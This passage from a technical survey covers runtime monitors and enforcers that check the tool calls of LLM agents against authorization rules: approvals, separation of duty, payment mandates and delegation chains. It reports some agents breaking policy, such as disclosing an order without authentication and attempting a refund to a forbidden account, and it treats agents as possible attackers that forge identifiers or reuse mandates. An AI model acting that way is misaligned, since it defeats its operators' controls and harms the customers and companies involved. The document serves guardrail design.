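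This proof relies on their logic letting formulas call any computable test on data. But Basin and colleagues point out that MFOTL has the same difficulty. The empty trace is a bad prefix of "always φ" exactly when no trace satisfies "always φ", and satisfiability is undecidable in MFOTL.

A monitor cannot be complete. The one that Bauer and colleagues built is sound, which means that if it reports "violated", the trace is a bad prefix. It is incomplete because it may answer "unknown" when the trace is already a bad prefix. It creates a small automaton for each value that a quantifier takes from an event, and combines the automata's verdicts with "and" or "or".

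The effect of incompleteness depends on the rule. For "the next event solves the puzzle", the monitor is at most one event late. For "eventually some event solves the puzzle", it may report "unknown" forever even though the puzzle has no solution. MonPoly avoids this second case by requiring time limits on future operators, so the only drawback is that an alarm may come later than the earliest possible point. For the approver rule there is no delay, because the first bad prefix ends with the bad payment itself.

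### Blocking a payment before it happens

A final verdict after pay(A, p2) is correct, but by then the money has gone. A monitor that can intervene is called an enforcer. For a rule about the past, turning a monitor into an enforcer takes only a small change. The system announces the payment before making it, and the enforcer checks the trace with the proposed event added. If the extended trace breaks the rule, the enforcer blocks the event.

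On T1, the enforcer adds pay(A, p2) to the first five steps, finds no witness and blocks the payment. The trace still has five steps and satisfies the rule. If Ana then approves p2, the company can retry the payment and the enforcer will allow it.

A QEA enforcer that blocked only on strong failure would never block a payment under the 2012 definition, because the approver rule mixes quantifiers. Under the sharper test, it would block the payment at step 6. An enforcer that blocked on every weak failure would be too strict for rules like Candidate Selection. It would prevent Eve from standing for the green party until Tom had ranked her, but under the rule's automaton he can rank her only after she stands.

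*Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, by Hublet, Lima and colleagues, extends this approach to MFOTL. They divide events into *suppressable* events, which the enforcer can block, *causable* events, which it can make happen, and events it can only observe. They require an enforcer to be sound, which here means that every trace it produces satisfies the rule. Ideally it is also transparent, which means that it doesn't change a trace that already satisfies the rule.

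The guarantee also depends on the connection between the enforcer and the system. Hublet, Basin and colleagues point out in *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* that developers must make the system report the right events for its actions. If one part of the payment software never reports its payments, the enforcer cannot block them.

### Causing a missing event

To enforce the deadline rule, the enforcer has to issue the receipt itself, because blocking events cannot make up for a missing one. This requires what Hublet and colleagues call proactive enforcement, in which the enforcer can act before each tick of the clock even if the system has reported nothing.

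Suppose the company pays p1 at hour 0 and the next event is a receipt for p2 at hour 50. A monitor reports a violation at hour 50. When the payment happens, an enforcer stores the obligation "receipt(p1) by hour 24". If the receipt has not arrived by hour 24, the enforcer causes receipt(p1) before the clock moves past that hour, so the rule is never broken.

The enforcer must also be fast enough that its processing time, plus the system's and the time for two messages between them, is less than the time between two clock ticks. If the system needs 100 milliseconds, the enforcer 50, and each message 20, the ticks must be more than 190 milliseconds apart.

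Hublet and colleagues implemented the method in a tool, WhyEnf, and tested it on rules from the GDPR, the European data protection law. One rule allows a company to use personal data only with consent or another legal ground, and the enforcer can block uses that break it. Another requires the company to delete data within 30 days of a request, so the enforcer may have to trigger the deletion. WhyEnf could enforce every rule in the study that existing monitors could check.

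Its successor, EnfGuard, is up to 30 times faster. In *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, Hublet, Lima and colleagues tested it on six benchmarks with real and artificial rules and logs. Its maximum rate was between 1,000 and 10,000 events per second, roughly the speed of the first-order monitors in the previous section, although the tests are not directly comparable.

### Which rules can an enforcer guarantee?

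No enforcer can guarantee a rule that forbids an event the enforcer can only observe. No algorithm can decide for every MFOTL formula whether an enforcer exists. For example, an enforcer that can only observe events succeeds exactly when no trace can break the rule, and it is undecidable whether such a trace exists.

Hublet and colleagues therefore define a fragment of MFOTL, called EMFOTL, in which the form of the rule guarantees that an enforcer exists. (An earlier paper, *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2022), showed for a more limited class of rules that a rule is enforceable exactly when it is equivalent to one in a simple fragment of this kind.) EMFOTL works through the formula from the inside out and determines whether the enforcer can make each part true or false:

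| Formula | To make it true | To make it false |
|---|---|---|
| an event | cause it | suppress it |
| not φ | make φ false | make φ true |
| φ and ψ | make both true | make one of them false |
| once φ | make φ true now | impossible, since φ may already have happened |
| eventually[0,b] φ | make φ true by the deadline b | keep φ false throughout |
| there exists x such that φ | choose a value for x and make φ true for it | make φ false for every value of x |

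The last entry also requires every value of x that makes φ true to occur in a present or past event or in the formula, because the enforcer cannot suppress φ for infinitely many values.

The approver rule meets all the conditions if payments are suppressable. For every a and p, it forbids pay(a, p) without a witness, and the enforcer can prevent a violation by suppressing pay(a, p). The payment event contains the values of a and p. The enforcer only has to check whether "there exists m" is true, and never has to make it true.

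The receipt rule without a deadline is outside the fragment because the enforcer never has to act at any particular moment. Adding any finite deadline makes the rule stricter, but also makes it enforceable if receipts are causable.

### Who becomes the witness?

If the missing event involves a "there exists", the enforcer also has to choose a value. Suppose that every payment needs an auditor within 24 hours:

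```
always, for every p:
    pay(p)  →  eventually[0,24h] ( there exists m such that assign(m, p) )
```

If nobody has assigned an auditor when the deadline arrives, the enforcer picks a value for m and causes assign(m, p). Any value satisfies the formula, including the name of a former employee.

The enforcer cannot guarantee the corrected requirement, "there exists m such that on_duty(m) and assign(m, p)", because it would have to make both parts true and it cannot put anybody on duty. EMFOTL correctly excludes this formula, since there may be no one on duty when the deadline arrives.

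Letting the enforcer choose a witness is dangerous in the approver rule. According to the table, an enforcer can make "once approve(m, p)" true by causing an approval now. If the engineer declares approvals and grants causable, an enforcer could respond to pay(A, p2) by creating approve(ana, p2) and letting the payment through. The trace would then satisfy the rule even though no person had approved the payment. The engineer should therefore declare payments suppressable and make grants, revocations and approvals events that the enforcer can only observe.

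For auditors, the engineer can specify the witness in advance. The formula can name a fixed post, as in assign(duty_auditor, p), or calculate a name from the payment, as in assign(auditor_for(p), p). Either way, the formula no longer contains a "there exists" for the enforcer to satisfy. EnfGuard supports functions like auditor_for, and Hublet and colleagues use such functions in a rule about computer failures to generate an alert containing the number of the affected data centre.

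## Which agent authorization rules need mixed quantifiers?

An enforcer can stop a bad payment if the system reports the payment before making it. Agents built on language models make this easy. To open a file or move money, the model writes a tool call, which names a function and its arguments, and an ordinary program runs the function and returns the result to the model. That program can check each call against the trace before running it.

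*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records each step of an agent as the tool name, arguments, result and position in the trace. For example, a search for a customer by email becomes find_user(email, u), where u is the customer number returned. An enforcer has to decide whether to allow a call before the result exists, so it needs the call and the result as separate events. Separating them also matters for conditions about the past, since a failed attempt to open a file should not entitle the agent to read it. In the formulas below, past events are calls that succeeded, and the event under test is a proposed call.

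### Rules that need only "for every"

An agent may read a file only while the file is open:

```
for every f:  always ( read(f) → ( no close(f) since open(f) ) )
```

There is one variable, every event carries it, and one slice per file is enough.

Harder cases come from customer service. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes several rules from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve customers of a simulated online shop and a simulated airline. The shop's agent must confirm who the customer is, by email or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. In one test, a customer called Sofia Li asked to return a camera and gave her order number. An agent with a different safeguard looked up the order and read out its details without checking who she was.

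The rule behind this case is that the agent may show an order only after authenticating its owner. Written out naively, it contains a "there exists":

```
always, for every o:
    show(o)  →  there exists u such that
                    owner(o) = u  and  once authenticated(u)
```

This looks like the approver rule, because one person u has to meet two conditions. But an order has exactly one owner, and the shop's database contains the name. If exactly one value of u satisfies "owner(o) = u", it makes no difference which quantifier the engineer writes:

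```
there exists u such that ( owner(o) = u and φ(u) )
    =   for every u:  owner(o) = u → φ(u)
    =   φ(owner(o))
```

The program that runs the tools can therefore look up the owner when the agent proposes the call, and record it in the event:

```
for every o and u:  always ( show(o, u) → once authenticated(u) )
```

Now slicing over o and u works. The event show(o1, sofia) goes only into slices where u = sofia, so other customers can't cause false alarms.

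The equivalence fails if an order has no owner or several. For an order number that doesn't exist, the "there exists" version blocks the call and the "for every" version allows it. The formula Kamath and colleagues use avoids this by explicitly requiring the order to exist. If two people shared an order, the "there exists" version would require the agent to authenticate only one of them, whereas the "for every" version would require it to authenticate both.

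Another shop rule concerns refunds, which must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card:

```
for every o and q:
    always ( refund(o, q)  →  q = original_method(o)  or  gift_card(q, owner(o)) )
```

This rule has no temporal operator apart from "always", so the monitor can check it with a lookup at the time of the refund and needs no history. The rule still needs enforcing. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its instructions but tried to send a refund for a credit-card purchase to a PayPal account because the customer insisted. Their formula for the rule is slightly too permissive because it tests only whether the payment identifier contains the text "gift_card", so something else has to check whose card it is.

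The shop's agent must also list the details of any change to an order and get an explicit "yes" from the customer. If d stands for all the details, the rule is simple:

```
for every d:  always ( change(d) → once confirm(d) )
```

The difficulty is in the events, because a customer's "yes" contains no details of the change it approves. The program has to attach those details to the "yes", or a "yes" to one change could justify another.

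### Forbidding a witness is easier than requiring one

The airline's agent may not cancel a trip if the customer has already flown any part of it. The rule mentions a flight segment s that belongs to the reservation r and has been flown, so again one value has to meet two conditions. But here the rule says that no such value may exist, and "there is no s" means "for every s, not":

```
for every r and s:
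    always ( cancel(r)  →  not ( once part_of(s, r) and once flown(s) ) )
```

Universal-only slicing handles this without redesign. The slice for r and s contains all three kinds of event, and the monitor checks for a "cancel" after both "part_of" and "flown". If s belongs to another trip, the slice has no "part_of" event and passes.

A blocklist forbids an action if something bad exists, such as a sanctioned supplier or an open complaint, and needs only "for every". A positive permission allows an action only if something good exists. If that something has to meet two conditions that the events do not already link, the rule needs both "for every" and "there exists".

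Having only "for every" is not a guarantee, though. The shop's agent may help only one customer per conversation:

```
for every u and v:  always ( serve(u) and once serve(v)  →  u = v )
```

The rule does not alternate quantifiers, but it uses the event name "serve" with two different variables, which the original method does not allow. The easiest solution is to store the authenticated customer w at the start of the conversation and record it in every event. The program can then reject serve(u, w) whenever u and w differ, without a temporal rule.

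### Approvers, requesters and second signatures

Suppose a company lets an agent prepare and send payments but wants people to approve them. The approver rule is then the natural requirement. To keep the formulas short, let valid(m, a, p) stand for the two conditions on the manager:

```
valid(m, a, p)  =  once approve(m, p)  and  ( no revoke(m, a) since grant(m, a) )
```

Most accounting departments want more than this. Under *separation of duty*, nobody may both request a payment and approve it, so that fraud takes at least two people. This adds a third condition on m:

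```
always, for every a and p:
    pay(a, p)  →  there exists m such that
                      valid(m, a, p)  and  not once request(m, p)
```

If Ana requests p4 and approves it herself, her approval does not count, and someone else with authority has to approve it. This rule has the same quantifier pattern as the approver rule, and slicing fails for the same reason.

Agents create a loophole in this formula. Suppose Ana tells her agent to prepare p4, and the log records request(agent7, p4). Ana then approves the payment. The formula is true, because no event request(ana, p4) ever happened, yet Ana has both started the payment and approved it. The event should record the person for whom the agent acts. If each agent works for one person, a lookup supplies the name, as it did for the owner of an order. If an agent works for several people and the log does not show who gave the instruction,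 the approver has to differ from all of them:

```
there exists m such that
    valid(m, a, p)  and
    for every x and n:  once request(x, p) and works_for(x, n)  →  m ≠ n
```

This puts a "for every" inside the "there exists", so poor logging has made the rule harder to check.

Large payments often need two approvers, a control that banks call dual control or the four-eyes principle:

```
always, for every a and p:
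    pay(a, p)  →  there exist m and n such that
                      m ≠ n  and  valid(m, a, p)  and  valid(n, a, p)
```

Universal-only slicing cannot handle the rule requiring two different approvers, for two reasons. The rule has a "there exists" inside a "for every", and it uses the event "approve" with two lists of variables, approve(m, p) and approve(n, p). Removing the names does not help, because if Ana clicks the button twice, a monitor without data reads "approve, approve" and counts two approvals.

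A quantified event automaton can use both variable lists, but it needs more states. It must track whether each manager has authority and whether each has approved, which gives 4 combinations for one manager and 4 × 4 = 16 for two. Adding the "violated" state makes 17, compared with 5 in the approver automaton. The number of bindings also grows. With 50 managers, each pair of account and payment has 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs of different managers. A first-order monitor needs no new tables, because it joins the table of valid managers with itself and keeps the rows in which the two names differ.

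The condition m ≠ n checks only that two names differ. Two agents that both work for Ana have different names, so they could satisfy it while acting for the same person. An agent's approval must therefore count as the approval of the person it works for, or not count at all.

### One reviewer for the whole change

A coding agent may change dozens of files at once. Different reviewers could each approve a few of them without anybody understanding the whole, so a company may require one person to have approved every file. This is the batch rule from the section on first-order monitors in a new setting. With an agent, there is a further danger that it edits a file after the review. The formula therefore asks for an approval with no later edit:

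```
always, for every c:
    submit(c)  →  there exists r such that
                      for every f:  once contains(c, f)
                                    →  ( no edit(f) since ok(r, f) )
```

The rule that a single reviewer must approve the current version of every file in a change has the pattern "for every change, there exists a reviewer, for every file". Suppose Rita approves both files in a change, the agent then edits the second file, and Sam approves the new version. Each file has a current approval, but neither reviewer has approved the current versions of both. Submitting the change breaks the rule, so Rita has to review the second file again.

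### Mandates for purchases

Payment companies face a similar problem when agents shop for people. Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for authentication standards. The alliance plans to develop specifications for agent payments from AP2 and a Mastercard design (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, is built on *mandates*, which are digitally signed permissions. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy certain items, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them. If the user is present, they see the finished order and sign both mandates. If not, they sign *open* mandates in advance, with constraints such as a list of merchants or a maximum price. The agent later signs *closed* mandates for a particular order and presents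 them with the open ones. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes the example of an instruction to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100.

In words, every purchase x needs a mandate d that the user has signed and that covers x. This is another "there exists" with two conditions. But the merchant never has to search for a suitable mandate, because the agent chooses one and presents it. The event is buy(x, d), and the rule needs only "for every":

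```
for every x and d:
    always ( buy(x, d)  →  once sign(d) and covers(d, x) )
```

A stricter company might require one standing mandate for everything an agent buys in a session:

```
for every s:  there exists d such that
    always, for every x:  buy(s, x)  →  once sign(d) and covers(d, x)
```

Here "there exists d" is a prefix quantifier, because the same mandate has to cover every purchase in the session. Suppose mandate d1 covers flights up to $500 and d2 covers hotels up to $300. An agent books a flight for $400 and a hotel for $200. Each purchase has a mandate that covers it, but neither mandate covers both, so the session breaks the rule.

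A monitor can check this rule by keeping the set of mandates that have covered every purchase in the session so far. Each purchase can only shrink the set. After the flight it is {d1}, and after the hotel it is empty. The violation is then final, since a mandate signed later cannot cover earlier purchases.

AP2 supports standing mandates in part. A user can allow an agent to reuse a Payment Mandate, for example once a month and at most 12 times, and can set a total budget for all the payments. The budget rule has no alternation:

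```
for every d:  always ( total paid under d  ≤  budget(d) )
```

But like the auction rule, it needs a free variable, here to store the running total.

The Checkout Mandate is less flexible. Its constraint on which items the agent may buy does not allow several orders under one mandate, because of the risk of duplicates. The specification also forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the recipient rejected it the last time. Taken literally, this rule would prohibit the repeated payments that the other constraint permits.

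### Delegation chains need recursion

Suppose Ana passes her authority over account A to an agent, which passes it on to a second agent, and so on. Write delegate(x, y, a) for the event in which x gives y authority over a. An agent z may pay from account a if a chain of delegations leads to z from somebody with a direct grant. Leaving out revocation, the condition for chains of a known length is:

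```
no delegation:    once grant(z, a)

one delegation:   there exists x such that
                      once grant(x, a) and once delegate(x, z, a)

two delegations:  there exist x and y such that
                      once grant(x, a) and once delegate(x, y, a)

and once delegate(y, z, a)
```

Each additional link in the delegation chain needs another variable. A company that limits chains to two delegations can connect these three formulas with "or". Without a limit, the rule would need infinitely many formulas.

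No cleverer finite formula can replace the list. To see why, take a very long chain in which x0 delegates to x1, x1 to x2, and so on. Put all the delegations at a single position in the trace, with one time stamp, so that the temporal operators have nothing to work with. Choose two agents, u and v, that are far from each other and from both ends of the chain, with u before v. Now consider two questions:

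- Does a chain of delegations lead from u to v?
- Does a chain of delegations lead from v to u?

The right answers are yes and no. But a result in logic known as Gaifman's locality theorem says that a first-order formula can only take account of what lies within a certain distance of the values it is asked about. The distance depends on the formula and not on the length of the chain. Within that distance, u and v look exactly alike, because each has a long run of delegations before it and another after it. If the chain is long enough, the formula gives the same answer to both questions, so one of its answers is wrong. (The result still holds if formulas can compare values with "<", but the proof is harder.)

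What the rule needs is recursion, a definition that refers to itself:

```
authority(z, a)  =  once grant(z, a)
                    or  there exists x such that
                            authority(x, a) and once delegate(x, z, a)
```

A rule system can do this, because a fact that one rule adds can trigger the same rule again. It is simpler still if only someone who already has authority may delegate it. The monitor then checks one link at a time:

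```
grant(m, a)          add Authority(m, a)
delegate(x, y, a)    if Authority(x, a) is present, add Authority(y, a)
                     otherwise ignore the delegation
```

Revocation reintroduces the difficulty, because finding the agents that should lose authority requires following the chains of delegation. If Ana loses her authority, every agent that received it only through her should lose it too, but an agent that also received it from Ben should keep it.

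Version 0.2 of AP2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. A company that needs it could have a trusted program check each delegation and record it as a direct grant. The payment rule would then need to check only direct grants, and the program would handle the recursion one delegation at a time.

### Letting the payment name its approval

Under AP2, the agent presents a mandate to the merchant, so the merchant does not have to search for one. The same change turns the approver rule into one that slicing can check. Each approval gets a unique identifier k, so the event becomes approve(k, m, p), and the payment must carry the identifier of the approval that justifies it.

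A first attempt might record the payment as pay(a, p, k). This fails. The event carries no value for m, so it enters the slices of all managers. The slice for A, p1, k1 and Ben contains "pay" and nothing else, and the monitor raises the same false alarm as before. But an identifier belongs to one approval, and an approval has one approver. The program can look up the name and record it in the payment event, as it did with the owner of an order:

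```
for every a, p, k and m:
    always ( pay(a, p, k, m)  →  once approve(k, m, p)
                                 and ( no revoke(m, a) since grant(m, a) ) )
```

In trace T1, Ana's approval becomes k1 and Ben's becomes k2. The payments at steps 4 and 6 become pay(A, p1, k1, ana) and pay(A, p2, k2, ben). Only two complete bindings now have a payment in their slice:

| Binding | Slice | Verdict |
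|---|---|---|
| A, p1, k1, ana | grant, approve, pay | pass |
| A, p2, k2, ben | approve, pay | fail |

Universal-only slicing now accepts the legitimate payment at step 4 and raises the alarm at step 6.

It also gives the right answer on T2, where Ana justifies the first payment of p3 and Ben justifies the second. Each payment names the approver who justifies it, so Ana's slice is "grant, approve, pay, revoke" and Ben's is "grant, approve, pay". Both slices pass, whereas the prefix form of the approver rule failed on this trace.

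Any trace that satisfies the new rule also satisfies the approver rule, because the manager named in each payment is a witness, but a trace can satisfy the approver rule and violate the new one. Suppose Ana and Ben have both approved a payment from account A, but only Ana has authority. If the agent cites Ben's approval, the enforcer blocks the payment, although the approver rule would allow it. The agent can try again and cite Ana's approval. Under the new rule, the agent has to find the witness, and the monitor only has to check it.

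Rules with several conditions can use the same idea. For separation of duty, the payment event also includes the requester's name, and the program compares the two names. For two approvers, the program checks that the agent has named two different people, then splits the payment into two events, one for each person. Slicing then checks each event as above, and no event name needs two lists of variables.

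For the coding agent, the reviewer can approve the whole change as one object, identified by its hash. A *hash* is a short code calculated from the content of one or more files, and in practice different contents never have the same hash. If h is the hash of the complete change, the rule becomes "submit(h) only after ok(h)". Any later edit produces a new hash, which the reviewer has not approved, so even a small correction requires the reviewer to approve the whole change again.

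### A gate that issues tokens

Alternatively, the agent can ask a trusted program, a gate, for permission. The gate looks for a manager who has approved the payment and has authority over the account. If it finds one, it issues a token t for that account and payment, which the agent can use once:

```
for every a, p and t:
    always ( pay(a, p, t)  →  once issue(t, a, p)
                              and not previous ( once pay(a, p, t) ) )
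```

The second condition is that the agent has not used the token before. The monitor for one slice needs four states: not issued, issued, used and violated. An agent cannot get around the rule by using a token for a different payment, because the slice for that payment contains no "issue" event.

The rule about payments no longer mentions managers, so the payment system doesn't need to know who they are. But the alternation has only moved into the gate, whose own rule is:

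```
always, for every t, a and p:
    issue(t, a, p)  →  there exists m such that valid(m, a, p)
```

A first-order monitor can check this rule on the gate's log, perhaps overnight. The payment system can use a fast slicing monitor during the day.

### What the company must now trust

The agent can fill in the identifier itself. If it invents an identifier, cites an approval of another payment, or gives a false name for the approver, the slice has no matching "approve" and the enforcer blocks the payment. This is safe as long as the agent cannot create approvals. AP2 imposes the same restriction. It treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker and requires users to give their consent on a *trusted surface*, a screen that no language model controls.

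The approval must also cover the amount the agent pays. If p is only an invoice number, the agent could raise the amount after Ana approves p. A closed Payment Mandate prevents this by including a hash of the merchant's signed order, so it cannot be used for any other order.

The rule with k lets the agent use one approval to justify any number of payments of p. To prevent this, the engineer can add a second rule, "for every k, at most one payment", and check it with a separate monitor that records only k from each payment event. Tokens already have this restriction.

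A monitor can detect reuse only if it observes both uses. Two merchants who receive the same mandate each see one valid purchase. AP2 lists this threat as double spending and makes the shopping agent mainly responsible for preventing it. The agent must not sign a second overlapping mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. Payment companies may reject overlapping mandates but do not have to. This arrangement is weak if the agent itself may be the attacker. As a remedy, the documentation suggests having ordinary program code check each mandate before the agent's key signs it. A company that controls its own payment system can do better by keeping the list of used identifiers in that system.

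*Whether anybody rechecks authority.* The rule with k tests the manager's authority at the moment of payment, as the approver rule does. The token rule tests it when the gate issues the token. The two disagree on this trace:

```
grant(ana, A), approve(ana, p1), issue(t1, A, p1), revoke(ana, A), pay(A, p1, t1)
```

The token rule accepts the payment, and the approver rule rejects it because Ana has lost her authority. The company can limit how long the two rules disagree by giving tokens a short life, for example with "once[0,60s] issue(t, a, p)". It can prevent the disagreement by having the gate cancel outstanding tokens when a manager loses authority, unless another manager can justify the same payment. To do this, the gate has to record which manager it relied on for each token.

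AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and its sample mandates last one hour. A mandate for 12 monthly payments has to last most of a year, so a company that uses one needs a way to withdraw it.

### The rules side by side

In the table, ∀ stands for "for every" and ∃ for "there exists". "Slicing" means universal-only slicing of the events as the rule first describes them.

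| Rule | Quantifier pattern | Does slicing suffice? | Possible redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file only while it is open | ∀ file | yes | none needed |
| Show an order only after authenticating its owner | ∀ order, with the owner from a lookup | yes, once the event carries the owner | none beyond the lookup |
| Refund only to the original method or a gift card | ∀ order, ∀ method | yes, and a lookup is enough | none needed |
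| Do not cancel a trip that the customer has partly flown | ∀ trip, ∀ segment | yes | none needed |
| Help one customer per conversation | ∀ customer, ∀ customer | no, one event name needs two variable lists | record the session's customer in every event |
| Stay within a mandate's budget | ∀ mandate, with a sum | no, the monitor has to add amounts | let the payment system keep the total |
| Approver with current authority | ∀ account, ∀ payment, ∃ manager | no | payment names its approval, or a gate issues a token |
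| Approver who is not the requester | ∀ account, ∀ payment, ∃ manager | no | payment also names the requester |
| Two different approvers | ∀ account, ∀ payment, ∃ manager, ∃ manager | no, for two reasons | payment names both, and the program splits it into two events |
| One reviewer for every file of a change | ∀ change, ∃ reviewer, ∀ file | no | reviewer approves a hash of the whole change |
| One mandate for all purchases of a session | ∀ session, ∃ mandate, ∀ purchase | no | fix the mandate when the session starts |
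| Authority through a delegation chain of any length | needs recursion | no | trusted program records each delegation as a direct grant |

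## What can current rule languages for agents express?

To express the approver rule, a language has to be able to check that an earlier approval and an earlier grant name the same manager, even though the payment doesn't contain that name. Several rule languages for agents appeared in 2025 and 2026. Some let an engineer write this condition into the rule, while others require the engineer to program it separately.

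### AGENT-C: two calls at a time

The system that Kamath and colleagues built is called AGENT-C. Its rules combine five predicates with "and", "or" and "not":

- *Forall* and *Exists* concern single calls, for example that no call may delete the directory "/root".
- *Before* requires an earlier call for every call of a certain kind, and *After* requires a later one.
- *Seq* requires two calls to occur in a given order at least once.

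AGENT-C translates each predicate into first-order logic, with quantifiers over moments in the trace. For example, this is the rule that somebody must have approved each payment, followed by its translation in words:

```
Before(pay(account = a, payment = p), True,
       approve(manager = m, payment = q), q == p)

for every moment t:  if the call at t is pay(a, p), then
    there exists an earlier moment t' such that
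        the call at t' is approve(m, q) and q = p
```

The second argument, True, means that the rule applies to all payments. A first attempt at the approver rule would add a second predicate for the grant:

```
Before(pay(account = a, payment = p), True,
       grant(manager = n, account = b), b == a)
```

The rule doesn't require m and n to be the same person. At step 6 of T1, Ben's approval satisfies the first predicate and Ana's grant satisfies the second, so AGENT-C allows the bad payment. Writing m in both places wouldn't help, because each predicate has its own quantifiers. The engineer can't put one predicate inside the other either, since the grammar doesn't allow a temporal predicate within a constraint.

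No cleverer combination works. (This argument is not from the papers cited, but it follows from the translation.) Consider two traces that begin in the same way:

```
both:     grant(ana, A), grant(ben, B), approve(ana, p1), approve(ben, p2)
trace 1:  then pay(A, p1), pay(B, p2)      each payment has a witness
trace 2:  then pay(B, p1), pay(A, p2)      neither payment has a witness
```

In both traces, each payment has one earlier approval that matches its identifier and one that doesn't, and one earlier grant that matches its account and one that doesn't. Each grant and each approval has one later payment that matches and one that doesn't. An AGENT-C predicate compares at most two calls at a time, so it has the same truth value on both traces, and so does any combination of predicates. This holds if the rule only tests whether names are equal, without mentioning particular names or looking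 anything up.

The same limit affects longer sequences. Kamath and colleagues suggest using three Seq predicates, one for each pair, to require calls A, B and C in that order. But the trace B, A, C, B satisfies all three predicates, even though it never has A, then B, then C.

### Lookups and the solver

AGENT-C can also look up information in the tools' databases, such as the owner of an order. These lookups run on the arguments of the proposed call, so for a payment they can use the account and the payment identifier but not the name of an earlier approver. A lookup called managers_of(a) could return a text that lists everyone with current authority over the account. The approver rule then fits into one predicate:

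```
Before(pay(account = a, payment = p), True,
       approve(manager = m, payment = q),
       q == p && contains(state(managers_of(a)), m))
```

Both conditions on m now concern the same approval. At step 6 of T1, the list for account A contains only Ana, so Ben's approval doesn't count. On T2, the list contains Ana at the first payment and Ben at the second, so both payments pass. This is the embedded form of the rule, except that a database replaces the history of grants and revocations. The list needs separators around each name, or an approval by Ana would count when only Diana has authority. The published translation supports this formula, but an engineer should test whether the software accepts a lookup inside "contains".

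Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' data while AGENT-C runs. This is reasonable for one customer's order, but less reasonable for authority over an account, which somebody may revoke between the lookup and the payment.

Before each call, AGENT-C combines the rules, the trace so far and the proposed call into a formula. It passes this formula to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Here, Z3 searches for a continuation of the trace that satisfies the rules. If none exists, the call would create a bad prefix, and AGENT-C rejects it. No algorithm can always decide whether such a continuation exists, so Z3 has a time limit of two minutes. AGENT-C allows a call only if Z3 finds a continuation, so a timeout blocks the call.

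An After rule, such as "a receipt must follow each payment", doesn't block the payment, because the receipt can still come later. When the model tries to finish, AGENT-C adds an end event and checks again. If a receipt is missing, the session ends in an error state.

### AgentLTL: quantifiers over lists

AgentLTL, by Elkoussy and Perez, has "for every" and "there exists" as part of the language, and an engineer can nest them and put them inside temporal operators. Each quantifier ranges over a list of values that a function extracts from the trace. A direct version of the approver rule, leaving out revocation, is:

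```
for every a in accounts, for every p in payments:
    CalledWith(pay, {a, p})  →  there exists m in managers such that
                                    CalledWith(approve, {m, p})
                                    and CalledWith(grant, {m, a})
```

This formula connects the approval with the grant correctly and rejects T1 because of A and p2. But CalledWith is true if the call occurs anywhere in the trace, so an approval that comes after the payment also counts. Adding "and not CalledWith(revoke, {m, a})" makes the formula too strict. It is false after the first four steps of T2 because Ana has lost her authority by then, even though she still had it when the payment left the account.

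Adding temporal operators to these built-in tests doesn't make them enforce order, because their results don't depend on the position at which the operator evaluates them. Elkoussy and Perez give the example "always (search → eventually cite)", which they describe as requiring a citation after every search. Under their formal definition, a trace where the citation comes before the search also satisfies it.

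However, engineers can define their own predicates as program functions, and these do receive the current position. With three such functions, AgentLTL expresses the approver rule exactly:

```
always, for every a in accounts, for every p in payments:
    paying(a, p)  →  there exists m in managers such that
                         approved_before(m, p) and has_authority(m, a)
```

The engineer programs "once" and "since" inside the functions, while the search for a witness stays in the formula. In the QEA version with sets, the engineer had to program that search as well.

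AgentLTL evaluates quantifiers by substitution. On T1, the two accounts and two payments produce four copies of the inner formula, joined by "and". Each copy contains one alternative per manager, joined by "or". At step 6 only the copy for A and p2 concerns the current payment:

```
paying(A, p2)  →  ( approved_before(ana, p2) and has_authority(ana, A) )
                  or ( approved_before(ben, p2) and has_authority(ben, A) )

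true           →  ( false and true )  or  ( true and false )   =   false
```

Nesting multiplies the number of alternatives needed at each position. T1 needs up to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the company with 50 managers needs up to 100 million, which is also the number of complete bindings in the QEA. Listing only the account and payment pairs that occur in payment events would reduce this to 500,000. Reducing it further is hard because the function that extracts a list can use the trace but not the values of the outer variables. It can't, for instance, return only the managers who approved p. A first-order monitor avoids this enumeration by joining tables.

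Before each call, AgentLTL checks the trace with the proposed call added. It applies only constraints that have a bad prefix and checks the others after the run ends. The direct version above has no bad prefix, since a later approval and grant can always make it true. AgentLTL would therefore never block a payment because of it. AgentLTL can enforce the version with position-aware functions, which does have a bad prefix.

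### Datalog: an extra variable means "there exists"

Palumbo and others first presented their system as PCAS. In a later version, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, call it FORGE. Its rules are in Datalog, a database language in which ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". The approver rule takes two lines:

```
Witness(x)  :-  Pay(x, a, p), Approved(m, p), Authority(m, a).
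Deny(x)     :-  Pay(x, a, p), not Witness(x).
```

The variable x is the proposed payment event. The variable m appears only on the right-hand side of the first line, so that line applies if at least one manager meets both conditions. The second line denies the payment if no manager does. FORGE evaluates the rules on the facts that hold just before the action, so the witness may be a different manager for each payment. It rejects the last step of T1 and accepts all of T2.

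Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false, so rules that use "not" need care. A rule that allows a payment when there is no revocation will let the payment through if the revocation record is missing. A missing approval record is safer because it blocks the payment.

Order also works differently in FORGE, which doesn't assume a single sequence of events. One event comes before another only if the same participant produced both in that order, or if a chain of messages and tool results connects them. Suppose that an engineer derives authority from the events themselves:

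```
Authority(m, a)   :-  Grant(g, m, a), not Revoked(g, m, a).
Revoked(g, m, a)  :-  Grant(g, m, a), Revoke(r, m, a), After(r, g).
```

If one administrator grants Ana authority and another revokes it, and nothing connects the two events, neither comes after the other, so After(r, g) is false and Ana keeps her authority. The company can prevent this by recording both events in one database or by supplying current authority as a fact.

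Datalog also allows recursion, which delegation chains require:

```
Authority(z, a)  :-  Grant(z, a).
Authority(z, a)  :-  Authority(x, a), Delegate(x, z, a).
```

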